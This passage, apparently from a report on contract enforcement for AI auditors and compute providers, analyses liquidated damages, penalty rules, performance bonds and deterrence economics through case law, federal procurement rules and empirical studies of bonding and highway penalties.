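Courts also consider the parties' bargaining power. Makdessi's side had negotiated for six months with expert lawyers, and the Court presumed that parties like these were the best judges of what was legitimate. The same presumption would apply to a large developer and an established auditor. It probably would not apply to a person who rents out a home graphics card by clicking "accept", but that person could still lose, as Beavis did because the notices in the car park were short and prominent.

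The English rule applies only to what a party owes for breaking a contract, so careful drafting can sometimes avoid it. For example, a price that varies with the supplier's performance, as with some service credits, may fall outside the rule. But judges look at the substance of a clause. In *Andrews* (2012), the High Court of Australia extended the Australian version of the rule to some charges that do not depend on a breach.

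Taking the money in advance does not necessarily avoid the rule. In a case from Jamaica, *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), the Privy Council refused to let a seller of land keep a 25 percent deposit when the customary deposit was 10 percent. The same reasoning could apply to a compute provider's stake if the provider forfeited all of it under the contract for a trivial breach. But the provider would have to sue to get it back, and a pseudonymous provider would first have to reveal its real name.

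### The federal rule

US officials have less freedom than the buyer in Makdessi's case. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.5* (2026) allows liquidated damages only for uncertain losses from lateness. The damages may not be punitive or serve as "negative performance incentives", the regulation's term for cuts in pay when results fall below a target. The daily rate has to be a forecast of loss, so an official who doubled it to frighten the contractor would break the rule.

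*Priebe* gives reasons for not enforcing penalties in government contracts. The government usually buys under ordinary contract law, under which damages compensate for losses. The majority reasoned that if the power to buy goods included a power to punish suppliers, any purchasing official could impose fines without permission from Congress. Justice Frankfurter, who dissented on other grounds, added that punishment is a job for society and should not enrich one party to a contract.

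Officials must also consider how the clause would affect prices and competition, since bidders may charge more to cover the risk or decide not to bid. If a contractor falls behind, the official must try to obtain performance promptly or terminate the contract and buy elsewhere, rather than let the daily charges accumulate. The agency head can reduce or waive the damages with the Treasury's approval.

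Unlike the federal rules on bonds, the rules on liquidated damages do not generally exclude services. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *Liquidated Damages—Supplies, Services, or Research and Development* (2000), has a blank for a dollar amount per calendar day of delay. An agency could use it in a fixed-price contract for an AI audit or rented processors. It would cover a late audit report but not a careless one that arrived on time. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System (2026) requires defence officials to use the equivalent construction clause in most building contracts above $900,000.

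The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) keeps liquidated damages but moves them to Subpart 11.4 in the model text, *FAR Overhaul*. Bradley (2025), in *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, told Commerce Department officials to follow the new text, mostly from 15 January 2026.

A correct rate can still produce a penalty if the government applies it wrongly. Fortis Networks agreed to do six jobs on military buildings by 11 June 2016, for a total of about $2.9 million. The jobs included soundproofing ducts for $28,406 and installing a ventilation system for $845,636. *It's Too Late, Baby*, an article from the National Contract Management Association, describes how the Army charged Fortis $735 a day for 787 days, until it finished the last job in August 2018. The charges came to $578,445, about a fifth of the contract price.

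Fortis did not dispute the Army's account of the facts, and in 2021 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled that the Army was entitled to liquidated damages. But Fortis had finished some of the six jobs long before the last one, and charging for those jobs until the end would have been a penalty. The Army therefore had to divide the damages among the jobs according to when it had accepted each. If it split the daily rate in proportion to the jobs' prices, for example, it could charge only about $211 a day while the ventilation system alone was unfinished.

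Compute contracts would often raise this problem, because providers may deliver processors in batches. If half of them arrive on time, a customer that goes on charging the full daily rate is claiming for machines it already has. (Half a cluster may be nearly useless for a large training run, in which case the contract should explain why the full rate continues.)

### Building and applying a daily rate

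For federal building projects, the liquidated damages rate should include the daily cost of keeping government inspectors on the job, plus other expected expenses such as renting a substitute building. In *Wise v. Stannard* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rate of $200 a day in a contract for two laboratories, which was set to cover extra inspection, rent, salaries and other expenses. In an example from NCMA, if a barracks for 100 soldiers is late and each soldier needs a hotel room at $150 a night, the rate would be $15,000 a day.

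Suppose a start-up is renting 200 processors, due on 1 March. If they are late, it will have to rent substitutes that cost $1.50 more per processor per hour, and pay an engineer $800 a day to keep its work running on the temporary machines:

200 × 24 × $1.50 + $800 = $8,000 a day

The start-up should keep this calculation. According to Cohen Seglias' *Liquidated Damages*, a law firm's guide to federal contract disputes, the contractor has to prove that the rate is a penalty once the agency shows that it set the rate reasonably. A figure copied from an old contract would be harder to defend.

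The provider delivers on 10 April, 40 days late. A flood closed the site for 10 of those days, and the contract excuses delays beyond the provider's control. It therefore owes:

(40 − 10) × $8,000 = $240,000

The start-up can deduct this $240,000 from its first bills. It doesn't have to show what it spent on substitutes, and it can usually keep the full sum even if they were cheaper than expected. The fixed sum also protects the provider. If the delay cost the start-up a $3 million customer, the start-up would still normally get only $240,000 for the delay. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' note *Liquidated damages and limitations of liability* lists limiting an otherwise open-ended liability as one of the clause's two main purposes.

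Much of the argument is about which days of delay to excuse. To decide, federal boards look at the project's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date. The start-up cannot charge for days when its own delay held up the whole installation. But if it took 10 days too long to approve the provider's engineers, and they had nothing to install until later, the provider gets no extra time.

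It is less clear whether a shortage of processors would excuse a compute provider. Under the standard federal default clause, a subcontractor's failure excuses the contractor only if neither of them could control the cause and the contractor couldn't have bought the goods elsewhere in time. If a chip supplier sold a provider's allocation to a higher bidder, the provider would probably have to pay damages.

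Many contracts also cap the total damages. If this one had a cap of $200,000, the provider would reach it after 25 chargeable days and would owe nothing more under the clause for further delay. Federal officials may set a maximum if it reflects the most the government would probably lose. A private provider might insist on a lower cap.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with both caps and termination in *Triple Point Technology, Inc v PTT Public Company Ltd* (2021). PTT, a Thai company, had ordered commodity-trading software under a contract that set damages at 0.1 percent of the undelivered work per day of delay. Triple Point finished the first two stages 149 days late, and PTT terminated the contract in March 2015 with other work unfinished. The Court of Appeal had allowed daily damages only for the stages Triple Point completed, so a supplier that never finished could have owed less for delay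 than one that finished late.

The Supreme Court restored the usual rule. Daily damages run until termination, even on work that the supplier never completes, and the customer must prove any later loss in the ordinary way. If the start-up had terminated on 10 April, it could have claimed the same $240,000 plus any extra cost of replacement processors that it could prove. Under the federal clause, daily damages instead continue after termination until the government has had a reasonable time to find a replacement, and the contractor also owes the extra cost of buying it.

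PTT's contract limited Triple Point's total liability to the price it had received, except for negligence. The Court held that the daily damages counted towards the limit. It also held, by three to two, that "negligence" included breaking the contractual promise to work with care. An auditor that signed the same wording would have no cap on its liability for a careless audit, which is probably the most serious claim it would face.

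### When the breach is hard to prove

In the legal tests for liquidated damages, "hard to prove" refers to the loss caused by a breach. The customer must still prove the breach itself, so the difficulty of proving a failure is not enough reason to recommend liquidated damages for it.

Suppose TokenRhythm Technologies' test for substituted models catches 69 percent of cheats and wrongly flags 6.9 percent of honest providers. If 50 of every 1,000 providers cheat, the test will flag about 34 cheats and 66 honest providers. A civil court usually requires proof that a breach is more likely than not, and a flag alone would fall short because a flagged provider is probably honest. A clause that sets damages at $100,000 per substitution would not change those odds. The customer could run the test again, but an honest provider with unusual settings might well fail every time.

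The customer also can't safely make up for a low detection rate by raising the sum. If it expects to catch one breach in three and each costs it $10,000, it may want to charge $30,000 for each breach it catches, because $10,000 may not be enough to deter breaches that usually go undetected. An American court would compare the $30,000 with the $10,000 loss. Section 356 allows for difficulty in proving the loss, but not in detecting the breach. An English court might be more sympathetic, since the £85 parking charge was openly a deterrent, though neither English case was decided on how often people escape detection.

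A better approach is to change what the supplier promises. An audit contract can require the auditor to run each listed test twice, keep the logs and show them to a second evaluator. A missing log is easier to prove than carelessness. But if the final report is sound and on time, an American court may decide, as in the egg case, that the missing log caused no loss and that the agreed sum was only meant to pressure the auditor to perform.

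The parties can reduce this risk by explaining in the contract what the log is for and basing the sum on the cost of not having it. If the second evaluator needs the log to check a result, and repeating the test would cost $4,000 in staff time and computing, then $4,000 is a reasonable forecast. But that sum is small compared with the harm that a bad audit might let through, and an auditor could keep every log while still choosing weak tests or misreading the results.

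### Bonds forfeited under a statute

A legislature can revive something close to the old penal bond. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Clark v. Barnard* (1883) concerned a $100,000 bond that Rhode Island required from the Boston, Hartford & Erie Railroad as a condition of letting it extend its line. Under the bond, the railroad had to finish the work before 1 January 1872. As security, the company deposited a certificate under which the city of Boston would pay $100,000 to the state's treasurer. The company went bankrupt in October 1870 and never built the extension.

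Those handling the bankruptcy wanted the money for the company's creditors and argued that a bond secures only actual damages. Everyone agreed that the state had suffered none. The Court accepted this as the general rule for bonds between private parties but gave Rhode Island the full $100,000. A state government does not lose money when a company fails to build a railway, and nobody could have calculated the public's loss, so a bond limited to provable damages would have been pointless. The Court concluded that the legislature had set the sum as a penalty for breaking a statutory duty.

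The Court relied partly on an earlier case about ship registration, *United States v. Montell*. Shipowners gave bonds promising not to misuse their registration papers, and larger ships required larger bonds. Chief Justice Taney treated the sum as a fixed punishment for an offence, even though the owner had given security for it in advance. A statute could similarly scale an AI auditor's bond to the computing power behind the model it audits.

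A clearly worded statute could require payments that a private American customer could not safely require by contract. It could make an auditor forfeit a fixed sum for hiding a conflict of interest, even if the conflict changed nothing in the report. It could also penalise a missing log, since the majority in *Priebe* objected that Congress had not authorised penalties, and Frankfurter thought Congress certainly could authorise them. The sum could also exceed the loss. In *Missouri Pacific Railway Co. v. Humes* (1885), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state law that made railways pay double damages for animals hurt where the railways had failed to build fences.

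The money could go to the public, so that a developer isn't paid for an audit failure that mainly endangered other people. But sureties would probably charge more for a bond, or refuse to write it, if they could lose the full amount over a breach that harmed nobody.

The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines sets an outer limit. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to declare $357,144 in lawful cash he was taking out of the country. The Supreme Court refused to let the government keep it all, because taking the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to the offence. A law that took a $50 million bond over one late form would face the same objection.

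The facts also favored Rhode Island. The state already held the Boston certificate when the company failed, so it did not have to compete with other creditors for the company's remaining assets. It still had to prove a breach, but this was easy because the company had not built the railway. If a statute required auditors to be careful, the regulator would have to prove carelessness, using much the same confidential evidence that a private customer would need.

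## What economic theory says a bond must cover

Courts compare an agreed sum with the customer's loss when deciding whether to enforce it. Whether the sum deters cheating depends on how much the supplier gains by cheating and how much cheating raises its chance of having to pay. The sum needed to deter cheating can therefore be well above what a court would enforce.

### The deterrence condition

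Suppose a builder can save $200,000 by leaving steel out of a wall, and the concrete will hide the omission. An inspector scans the finished wall. Walls with missing steel fail the scan 25 percent of the time, and sound walls fail it 2 percent of the time. A builder whose wall fails the scan loses a fixed sum.

Cheating raises the builder's chance of losing that sum from 2 percent to 25 percent, which is 23 percentage points. It stops being profitable when

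0.23 × sum at risk ≥ $200,000

so the sum has to be about $870,000. In general,

sum at risk ≥ gain from cheating ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

The difference between the two rates is called the detection gap. Dividing by the detection rate alone would give $800,000, which is too low because an honest builder sometimes loses the money too.

With an $870,000 bond, false flags cost an honest builder about $17,400 per job on average, and the builder will add at least this much to its price. If the customer keeps the forfeited money, it recovers that amount on average, but the builder still carries the risk. Over 50 honest jobs, the builder has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one scan, and one failure could ruin a small firm. Small honest builders might therefore add much more than $17,400 to their prices, or not bid.

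The quality of the inspection changes these figures a great deal:

| Inspection | Cheats who fail | Honest builders who fail | Sum needed | Average cost to an honest builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 25% | 2% | $870,000 | $17,400 |
| Poor scan | 5% | 2% | $6.7 million | $133,000 |
| Better scan | 60% | 2% | $345,000 | $6,900 |
| Original scan, failing more walls on suspicion | 60% | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 |

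The last inspector catches as many cheats as the better scanner, but only by failing one in five honest builders. The bond needed is smaller than with the original scan, but honest builders pay almost six times as much.

With a bond, the builder risks losing only what the surety could recover from it. If the penal sum is $870,000, that might be $200,000 or nothing.

### From criminal law to posted bonds

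The idea behind this condition comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time. If the offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f dollars, the offender's expected utility is

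p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who cares only about the average result, this comes to Y − pf, so a punishment of Y ÷ p removes the expected gain. The formula leaves out the false-flag rate because it describes only offenders.

A larger punishment can therefore offset a low chance of conviction. If there are no false flags, a 1 percent chance of losing $20 million would deter the builder as well as a 50 percent chance of losing $400,000. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best by catching very few of them and punishing those very heavily, because inspection costs money while a fine mostly transfers it.

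He did not think this described real offenders. Data on serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his theory this means that they like taking risks, in which case rare but enormous punishments are no longer the best policy. He also suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Similarly, an inspector who knows that a failed scan will bankrupt the builder may give the builder the benefit of the doubt, so raising the sum at risk in a bond could lower the detection rate.

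Becker and Stigler (1974) introduced posted bonds into this theory in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, which considered police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. They proposed that a new officer pay an entrance fee, earn income on it while employed, and get it back at retirement unless dismissed for misconduct. If an officer could take a $10,000 bribe with a 20 percent chance of losing the fee, the fee would have to be at least $50,000 to deter him. Similarly, an AI auditor is hired to find other people's failings, and someone may pay it to overlook them. But a developer with a product launch at stake could offer a far larger bribe than a motorist facing a speeding ticket.

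*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) starts with a model in which a firm can demand any bond it likes from its workers. The firm's best plan is to spend nothing on monitoring and set the bond at the gain from shirking divided by whatever small chance of detection remains. In practice, firms monitor heavily and rarely require bonds paid up front. About 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983.

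A shortage of cash only partly explains why firms rarely require bonds from workers, because most workers have some savings and firms don't take even those. A better explanation is that an employer holding a large bond might falsely accuse the worker in order to keep it. Giving forfeited bonds to charity would not solve the problem, because the employer could still threaten to declare the bond forfeited unless the worker accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether readers would entrust them with $10,000 that they could only give away. An AI developer that decided whether its auditor had failed could apply similar pressure, even if the forfeited money went to a public fund.

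Dickens and colleagues doubted that false accusations were the main obstacle to requiring bonds for most employers. If they were, large firms with good reputations could demand bigger bonds and pay less overall, but large firms pay more. They suspected that fairness mattered most, because harsh penalties offend honest workers and managers hesitate to impose them. Fairness may matter less between companies, which are used to contracts involving large sums, though a small nonprofit auditor might also see a demand for a large deposit as a sign of distrust.

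### Lost future income and the detection gap

A supplier that fails an inspection may lose future work as well as its bond. Qazi combines these losses in a model of networks where people rent out their own equipment. In each period, a supplier privately learns something, such as the state of its hardware or the demand for its service, and then decides whether to do the work properly. Each check reveals only a pass or a fail. A supplier that fails forfeits part of its stake and goes on probation at lower pay until it passes enough later checks.

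For each possible shortcut, Qazi divides the gain by the detection gap, and calls the largest result the deterrence ratio. Honest work is the supplier's best choice in every period if and only if

forfeited stake + discounted future income lost ≥ deterrence ratio

The shortcut that requires the largest bond is not always the most profitable one. Suppose the builder could also skip some waterproofing, which saves only $30,000 but raises the chance of failure by one percentage point. Deterring this would require a bond of $3 million ($30,000 divided by 0.01), compared with $870,000 for the steel.

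Future income can replace much of the stake, but the customer has to pay for it. In one of Qazi's examples, honest work costs a supplier 10 units per period, the supplier could earn 2 elsewhere, and the deterrence ratio is 20. The network can take a stake of at most 10, so the threat of losing future income has to provide the rest of the deterrence. The network pays 13.5 units to suppliers on probation and about 24 to those in good standing, who would need only 12 to cover their costs and match what they could earn elsewhere. An AI auditor that works for free or at cost has little future profit to lose, though it may care about its reputation for other reasons.

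Qazi's proof that no pass-or-fail penalty can deter an undetectable shortcut is short. The advantage of cheating is

gain − detection gap × total penalty

If the gap is zero, the penalty does not reduce the supplier's gain from cheating. The statistical test for substituted models had a gap close to zero when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. If the gap is negative, a larger penalty makes cheating more attractive. Suppose reviewers fail 5 percent of honest audit reports, because honest auditors disclose missing evidence, but only 3 percent of polished reports from auditors who skipped the difficult tests. With a $1 million bond, a dishonest auditor would lose $20,000 less on average than an honest one, and would also save the cost of the skipped tests.

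The proof covers only penalties that depend on a single pass-or-fail result. A reviewer who also reads the test logs or repeats some of the tests might find a gap that a reviewer who sees only the report cannot. Qazi considers AI computation among the hardest services to secure, because networks check it by sampling outputs, and the gap shrinks towards zero as imitations improve. Storage is much easier to secure, since a cryptographic check will almost always show whether a supplier has deleted the data.

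In the same model, if the building inspector scans a random half of the walls, both failure rates halve, so the builder has to put up twice as much money, about $1.74 million. The average cost of false flags stays at $17,400, because they are half as frequent and twice as expensive. The builder must not know in advance which walls the inspector will scan.

The result also assumes that inspectors report truthfully, that the network imposes every penalty automatically, and that suppliers care only about their average earnings and can replace a forfeited stake at once. The model leaves out gains that grow with the supplier's reputation. This omission matters for AI auditors because a clean report from a trusted auditor is worth more to a developer than one from an unknown firm. An auditor's reputation gives it something to lose, but may also raise the bribe a developer would offer.

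Qazi also assumes that suppliers cannot lower their chance of failing by spending more than honest work requires. If they can, a large penalty may encourage wasteful precautions, such as hundreds of pages of documentation that help an auditor pass its review without improving the audit.

Finally, it must not be worthwhile for a supplier on probation to return under a new name. The cost includes the expense of setting up a new identity, the forfeited stake and the income lost while the old stake remains locked. If the total is less than the supplier gains by escaping probation, the threat of lower pay deters much less.

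### When the law caps the sum

Suppose the customer reasonably forecasts that the missing steel would cost it $500,000 in repairs. An American court applying the penalty rule would probably not enforce a clause for $870,000. Under a $500,000 clause, a builder who left the steel out would pay on average only $115,000 more than an honest builder, and would still gain $85,000 by cheating.

Damages equal to the loss deter only if the detection gap is at least the gain divided by the loss, which is 40 percent here. Dickens and colleagues describe the same conflict with the penalty rule in employment.

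Better inspection avoids the conflict. If the scan caught 42 percent of cheats and still failed only 2 percent of honest builders, the $500,000 clause would be enough. The customer could also send the inspector before the builder pours the concrete, when missing steel is easy to see. For an AI audit, this might mean having a second evaluator watch some of the tests.

Withholding part of the price would not entitle the customer to keep more than the $500,000. It can still improve deterrence if the customer holds the money long enough for defects to appear, which raises the detection rate.

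The loss of future work has a legal advantage as a deterrent. Dickens and colleagues note that American courts have usually treated dismissing a dishonest employee as a business decision, even if the employee loses more than the dishonesty cost the employer. A customer is also usually free to give its next contract to another builder. If the builder expected to earn $100,000 a year from this customer for the next five years, that income would be worth about $379,000 today at a 10 percent discount rate. Losing it, together with the $500,000 clause, would be just enough to deter the builder.

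The threat of losing repeat business works badly against a new supplier that has none yet, or one on its last job. Workers face a similar threat, because pay often rises with age and they would lose the later, better-paid years if dismissed. In *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, Akerlof and Katz show that this threat is not a perfect substitute for a bond paid at the start.

A legislature could set the forfeit at $870,000, as Rhode Island set a fixed sum for its unfinished railway, but the scan would still wrongly flag some honest builders. If the threat deterred every builder from leaving out the steel, every builder that failed the scan and lost $870,000 would be honest. The legislature would presumably want an appeal or a second test, which would have to clear honest builders without clearing too many cheats.

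### Suppliers with too little to lose

The condition also fails if the supplier cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm, because either would cost them everything they have. People in this position take too little care. They may also take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

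The effect depends partly on the legal rule. Suppose an AI auditor with $2 million has a 2 percent chance of missing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. An extra test costing $30,000 would halve that chance and prevent $1 million of harm on average, so the auditor should run it.

Under strict liability, the auditor pays for any harm from a missed flaw, however careful it was. The test lowers its chance of losing $2 million by one percentage point, which is worth $20,000. That is less than the test costs, so the auditor skips it. Under a negligence rule, an auditor that runs the test owes nothing even if it still misses the flaw. The test removes the whole 2 percent risk and is worth $40,000, so the auditor runs it. With only $1 million in assets, it would skip the test under either rule.

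Shavell shows that a negligence rule can produce proper care from people who own less than the harm they might cause. His ranking of negligence above strict liability depends on his assumption that care takes effort but costs no money. A later analysis, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that people take more care under strict liability than under negligence when care costs money. A negligence rule also requires proof that the auditor was careless.

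Suppliers can also make themselves judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) extends the theory to firms' own financial choices. For example, an auditing company could pay its profits out to its owners each year and keep almost nothing. A customer that checked the company's accounts before signing would then have to keep checking them.

Compulsory liability insurance gives victims someone to sue, but it may make suppliers less careful. If insurers can observe how careful suppliers are, they can charge careless ones more, and Shavell finds that suppliers then take the right amount of care. If insurers cannot observe this, a fully insured supplier has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The company might train its operators less thoroughly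 than if it were uninsured and could lose its $200 million.

A surety bond preserves more of the incentive, because the supplier has to repay the surety. An auditor with $2 million in assets and a $100 million bond would still stand to lose its $2 million. The other $98 million would compensate victims, but it would make the auditor more careful only if the surety could identify careless auditors and charge them more or refuse to cover them.

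Regulators could instead admit only suppliers with enough assets to pay for the worst harm. Shavell objects that this would exclude too many. A chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage in a rare accident but only $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude firms that could easily pay $100,000 and would have been reasonably careful. A similar requirement for AI auditors might leave only large accounting and consulting firms, whether or not they were the best at testing AI systems.

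He also considers making related parties, such as a parent company, liable. This helps if they have assets and some control over the supplier. Safety regulation and criminal penalties do not depend on the supplier's wealth in the same way. A regulator could require the $30,000 test directly, but it would have to know which test to require.

### The cost of locked capital

Even a supplier that can afford a large deposit can't use that money for anything else while it is held. If the builder deposits $870,000 for two years and could otherwise earn 8 percent a year on it, the deposit costs the builder about $139,000 in lost earnings. Unlike the cost of false flags, this cost does not return to the customer as income, and an honest builder bears it on every job.

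If the builder passes on this cost, a deposit may cost the customer more than it saves. Missing steel costs the customer $500,000, so paying $139,000 to prevent it makes sense only if more than about 28 percent of builders would otherwise cheat. A customer that mostly deals with honest builders would gain more by spending some of the money on a better scan, which would also reduce the deposit it needs.

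A bank's letter of credit, which pays on demand, has a similar cost because banks prefer contractors to secure it with liquid assets, according to a report from the National Academies. A surety bond is usually cheaper. At 3 percent of the penal sum, an $870,000 bond would cost about $26,000. But the builder stands to lose as much as with a deposit only if the surety can find and reach $870,000 of the builder's assets and the customer has the right to claim that much.

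### Reckless bids and surety screening

A supplier with little to lose may also bid too low. In *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003) model an auction in which all firms have the same costs but different amounts of wealth. The cost of the job is uncertain, and a firm that runs out of money can abandon the job.

Suppose several compute providers bid to supply a year of processing. The job will cost $8 million if hardware prices fall and $12 million if they rise, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A provider with at least $2 million of its own would bid $10 million, the average cost. A provider with only $500,000 can bid $8.5 million. If prices fall, it makes $500,000. If they rise, the job would lose $3.5 million, but the provider goes bankrupt and loses only its $500,000. It breaks even on average because the customer bears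 the rest of the loss.

The weakest firm therefore tends to win. More competition makes this worse, because it becomes more likely that at least one bidder is weak. If a fifth of firms could not survive a bad result, one of them would win 67 percent of auctions with five bidders and 89 percent of auctions with ten. (If some firms also had lower costs than others, more bidders could help the customer by bringing in a more efficient one.)

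Bonds reduce the problem because sureties charge weak firms more. In the model, sureties know exactly how much each firm owns and compete until they make no extra profit. With a safe interest rate of 5 percent, a $4 million bond would be enough in this example. A solvent provider would pay $200,000 for it, while the provider with $500,000 would pay $1.7 million because the surety would have to rescue it half the time. Both would then bid $10.2 million, and either the provider or its surety would always finish the job. A real surety would probably refuse the weaker provider.

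The bond has to exceed the possible $2 million overrun because weak firms pay their high premiums out of the contract price, which leaves them less money for the work. A bond for the full price would also work, but it would raise bids to about $10.5 million without adding protection. Calveras and colleagues therefore argue that the American practice of bonding the whole price can be excessive. In their model, the bond needed depends on how uncertain the cost is, so a large but predictable job may need only a small bond.

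This criticism depends on how sureties set their prices. Calveras and colleagues assume that a surety must set aside the whole penal sum. *Surety Bonds with Fair and Unfair Pricing* (Wambach and Engel, 2010) adjusts the pricing and finds that full cover or more is best when sureties charge only for the expected loss. If sureties add a charge proportional to the money at risk, stronger contractors become more likely to win. ENR's *Surety Guarantees* reports that some American states have cut the required cover on very large projects to a quarter or a third of the cost because full bonds were driving bidders away.

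The customer could also make the lowest bid less certain to win. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025) argue in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* that adding a lottery to an auction can reduce the risks from bidders with limited liability, though they call the evidence still modest.

This kind of screening suits compute providers better than auditors. A surety can use a provider's debts and electricity contracts to estimate whether the provider would survive a change in hardware prices, but an auditor's accounts would not show whether its staff read the evidence.

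## What field studies and experiments found

Calveras and colleagues' model predicts that weak contractors will win more work if nobody has to buy a bond. Economists could test this because the US government, adjusting for inflation, raised the threshold for requiring performance bonds on federal building contracts from $100,000 to $150,000 on 1 October 2010. A $120,000 roof repair therefore needed a bond in September but not in October.

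### When small federal projects lost their bonds

In *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) used this change to estimate the effects of bonds, with data on US government contracts from 2005 to 2015. They found that bonding reduced delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent. After subtracting the premiums, which contractors add to their bids, they estimated savings of about 4 percent of the federal construction budget, and 16 percent for mid-size projects.

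Comparing contracts from before and after the change wouldn't isolate the effect of bonds, because the government cut paperwork on the same day. For contracts above the old threshold, officials had to follow formal bidding procedures, and contractors had to justify their costs and report on progress. Building contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 stopped requiring both the bond and this paperwork. Other service contracts of the same size had never needed bonds, so only their paperwork changed.

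An earlier version of the study, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018), in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, explains how they separated the two effects. Suppose small building jobs finished 8 days later after the change, while larger ones, which still needed bonds, finished 2 days later. The small jobs have slipped by 6 days relative to the large ones. Suppose small service jobs meanwhile gained 4 days on large service jobs, thanks to the lighter paperwork. The builders should have gained those 4 days too, so losing the bond must have cost them 10:

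(8 − 2) − (−4) = 10 days

The paper measures delay with a score, the planned time divided by the actual time, so a job planned for 100 days that takes 125 scores 0.8. In the 2018 version, losing the bond lowered the score of small building jobs by 0.067, from an average of 0.763. A job planned for 100 days would then take about 144 days instead of 131. The matching score for costs fell by 0.037. These are drops of 9% and 4.2%, close to the published figures.

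The estimate of the effect on time is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 16 percent, partly because the data include only 90 small building contracts from after the change, compared with 947 from before it.

The result for delays also depends on which contracts are used for comparison. The main estimate compares small jobs with those above $150,000, and the large building jobs averaged about $6.3 million before the change. When Giuffrida and Rovigatti instead used contracts below $100,000, which never needed bonds, the effect on the time score fell from 0.067 to 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on costs remained. Both effects appeared only when they controlled for which government office had awarded the contract.

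In one contrary result, the average cost overrun on contracts that officials amended fell by about $68,000 when the bond requirement ended. But overruns on the small building jobs had averaged only about $39,000, so most of that fall must come from changes in the other groups.

The method also assumes that cutting paperwork helped builders as much as it helped other firms. If it did nothing for builders in the example above, losing the bond added only 6 days. Many contracts also cluster just below the thresholds, which suggests that some officials or builders set prices to avoid the extra requirements. Those jobs may differ from the rest in ways that the data don't record.

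Some evidence suggests that sureties had been keeping weaker firms out. Of the firms that began winning contracts in the $100,000 to $150,000 range after the change, 15 percent had previously won only smaller ones. Giuffrida and Rovigatti found shares of 5 and 10 percent when they repeated the comparison around dates in 2008 and 2012, when the threshold did not change. This fits the theory, although lighter paperwork could also have encouraged small firms to try for bigger jobs. The federal data don't cover the sureties themselves, so nobody could check which firms they had turned down or how often they had visited building sites. In the published article, Giuffrida and Rovigatti call their evidence on both screening and monitoring suggestive.

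Fewer than 1 percent of federal building contractors default, and Giuffrida and Rovigatti suggest this may be because sureties reject the firms most likely to default. Their explanation weakens the common argument that the low default rate shows bonds are a waste of money.

They also found that official checks helped less than the surety's. Removing the paperwork improved the time score by 7.2 percent and the cost score by 5.3 percent. The only clear improvement was in offices with a poor record of managing contracts. A regulator that supervised AI auditors by requiring more paperwork might therefore make matters worse if its staff were inexperienced.

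The contracts that no longer had bonds averaged about $124,000 and were planned to last about six months, so they were closer in size to an AI audit than to a data centre. But construction differs from AI auditing because sureties have long experience judging builders, and an official can see whether a roof is finished.

### Daily charges on highways

Highway contractors in Minnesota have to post a bond, and they rarely default. They finish late much more often, and the state charges a daily penalty when they do. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) used engineers' daily reports on weather, delays and working hours to see how contractors respond to the penalty.

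In their model, a contractor rents equipment by the day and pays higher wages for longer hours. Working faster saves rent but raises the wage bill. The cheapest number of hours to work each day is

hours = √[(daily rent + daily penalty) ÷ (workers × wage rise per extra hour)]

where the penalty counts only if the job will be late. Take a contractor with 20 workers, whose hourly wage rises by $2 for each extra hour in the working day, and equipment that costs $2,560 a day. Without a penalty, it works 8 hours a day. A penalty of $1,440 a day makes it willing to work up to 10. If bad ground means that it needs 9 hours a day to meet the deadline, it works 9 and finishes exactly on time. If it needs 12, it works 10 and pays for the days it is late. The state would have to charge $3,200 a day to get 12 hours.

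The Minnesota data look much like this. Many projects finished exactly on the deadline, even though the surprises builders faced varied smoothly from good to bad. Builders also worked faster after bad luck. Projects with larger penalties were less likely to finish late, but this is weaker evidence, because the state sets the penalty by contract size and large contracts differ from small ones in other ways. The largest contracts have the smallest penalties relative to their price, and they finish late most often.

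A deadline gives a builder that is ahead of schedule no reason to hurry, even if every day of roadworks delays thousands of drivers. Lewis and Bajari used their estimates of builders' costs to simulate a contract that instead charges the builder for every day it takes, at 10 percent of the cost to drivers. On an average contract of $1.2 million, they found that the existing deadlines and penalties are worth about $26,000 more to society than no time incentive, while the daily charge would be worth $267,000 more. The charge would add little risk for builders, whose payments would typically vary by about $12,000. Because the builder would owe the charge even if it finished early, a court might treat it as part of the price and not apply the penalty rule.

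These gains come from a simulation that holds the builder's crew and equipment fixed and assumes that hurrying doesn't affect quality. The assumption about quality is reasonable for roads, where a state engineer checks materials and workmanship during the job. Most AI audits have no such inspector, and an auditor charged for each day it took could save money by reading less of the evidence.

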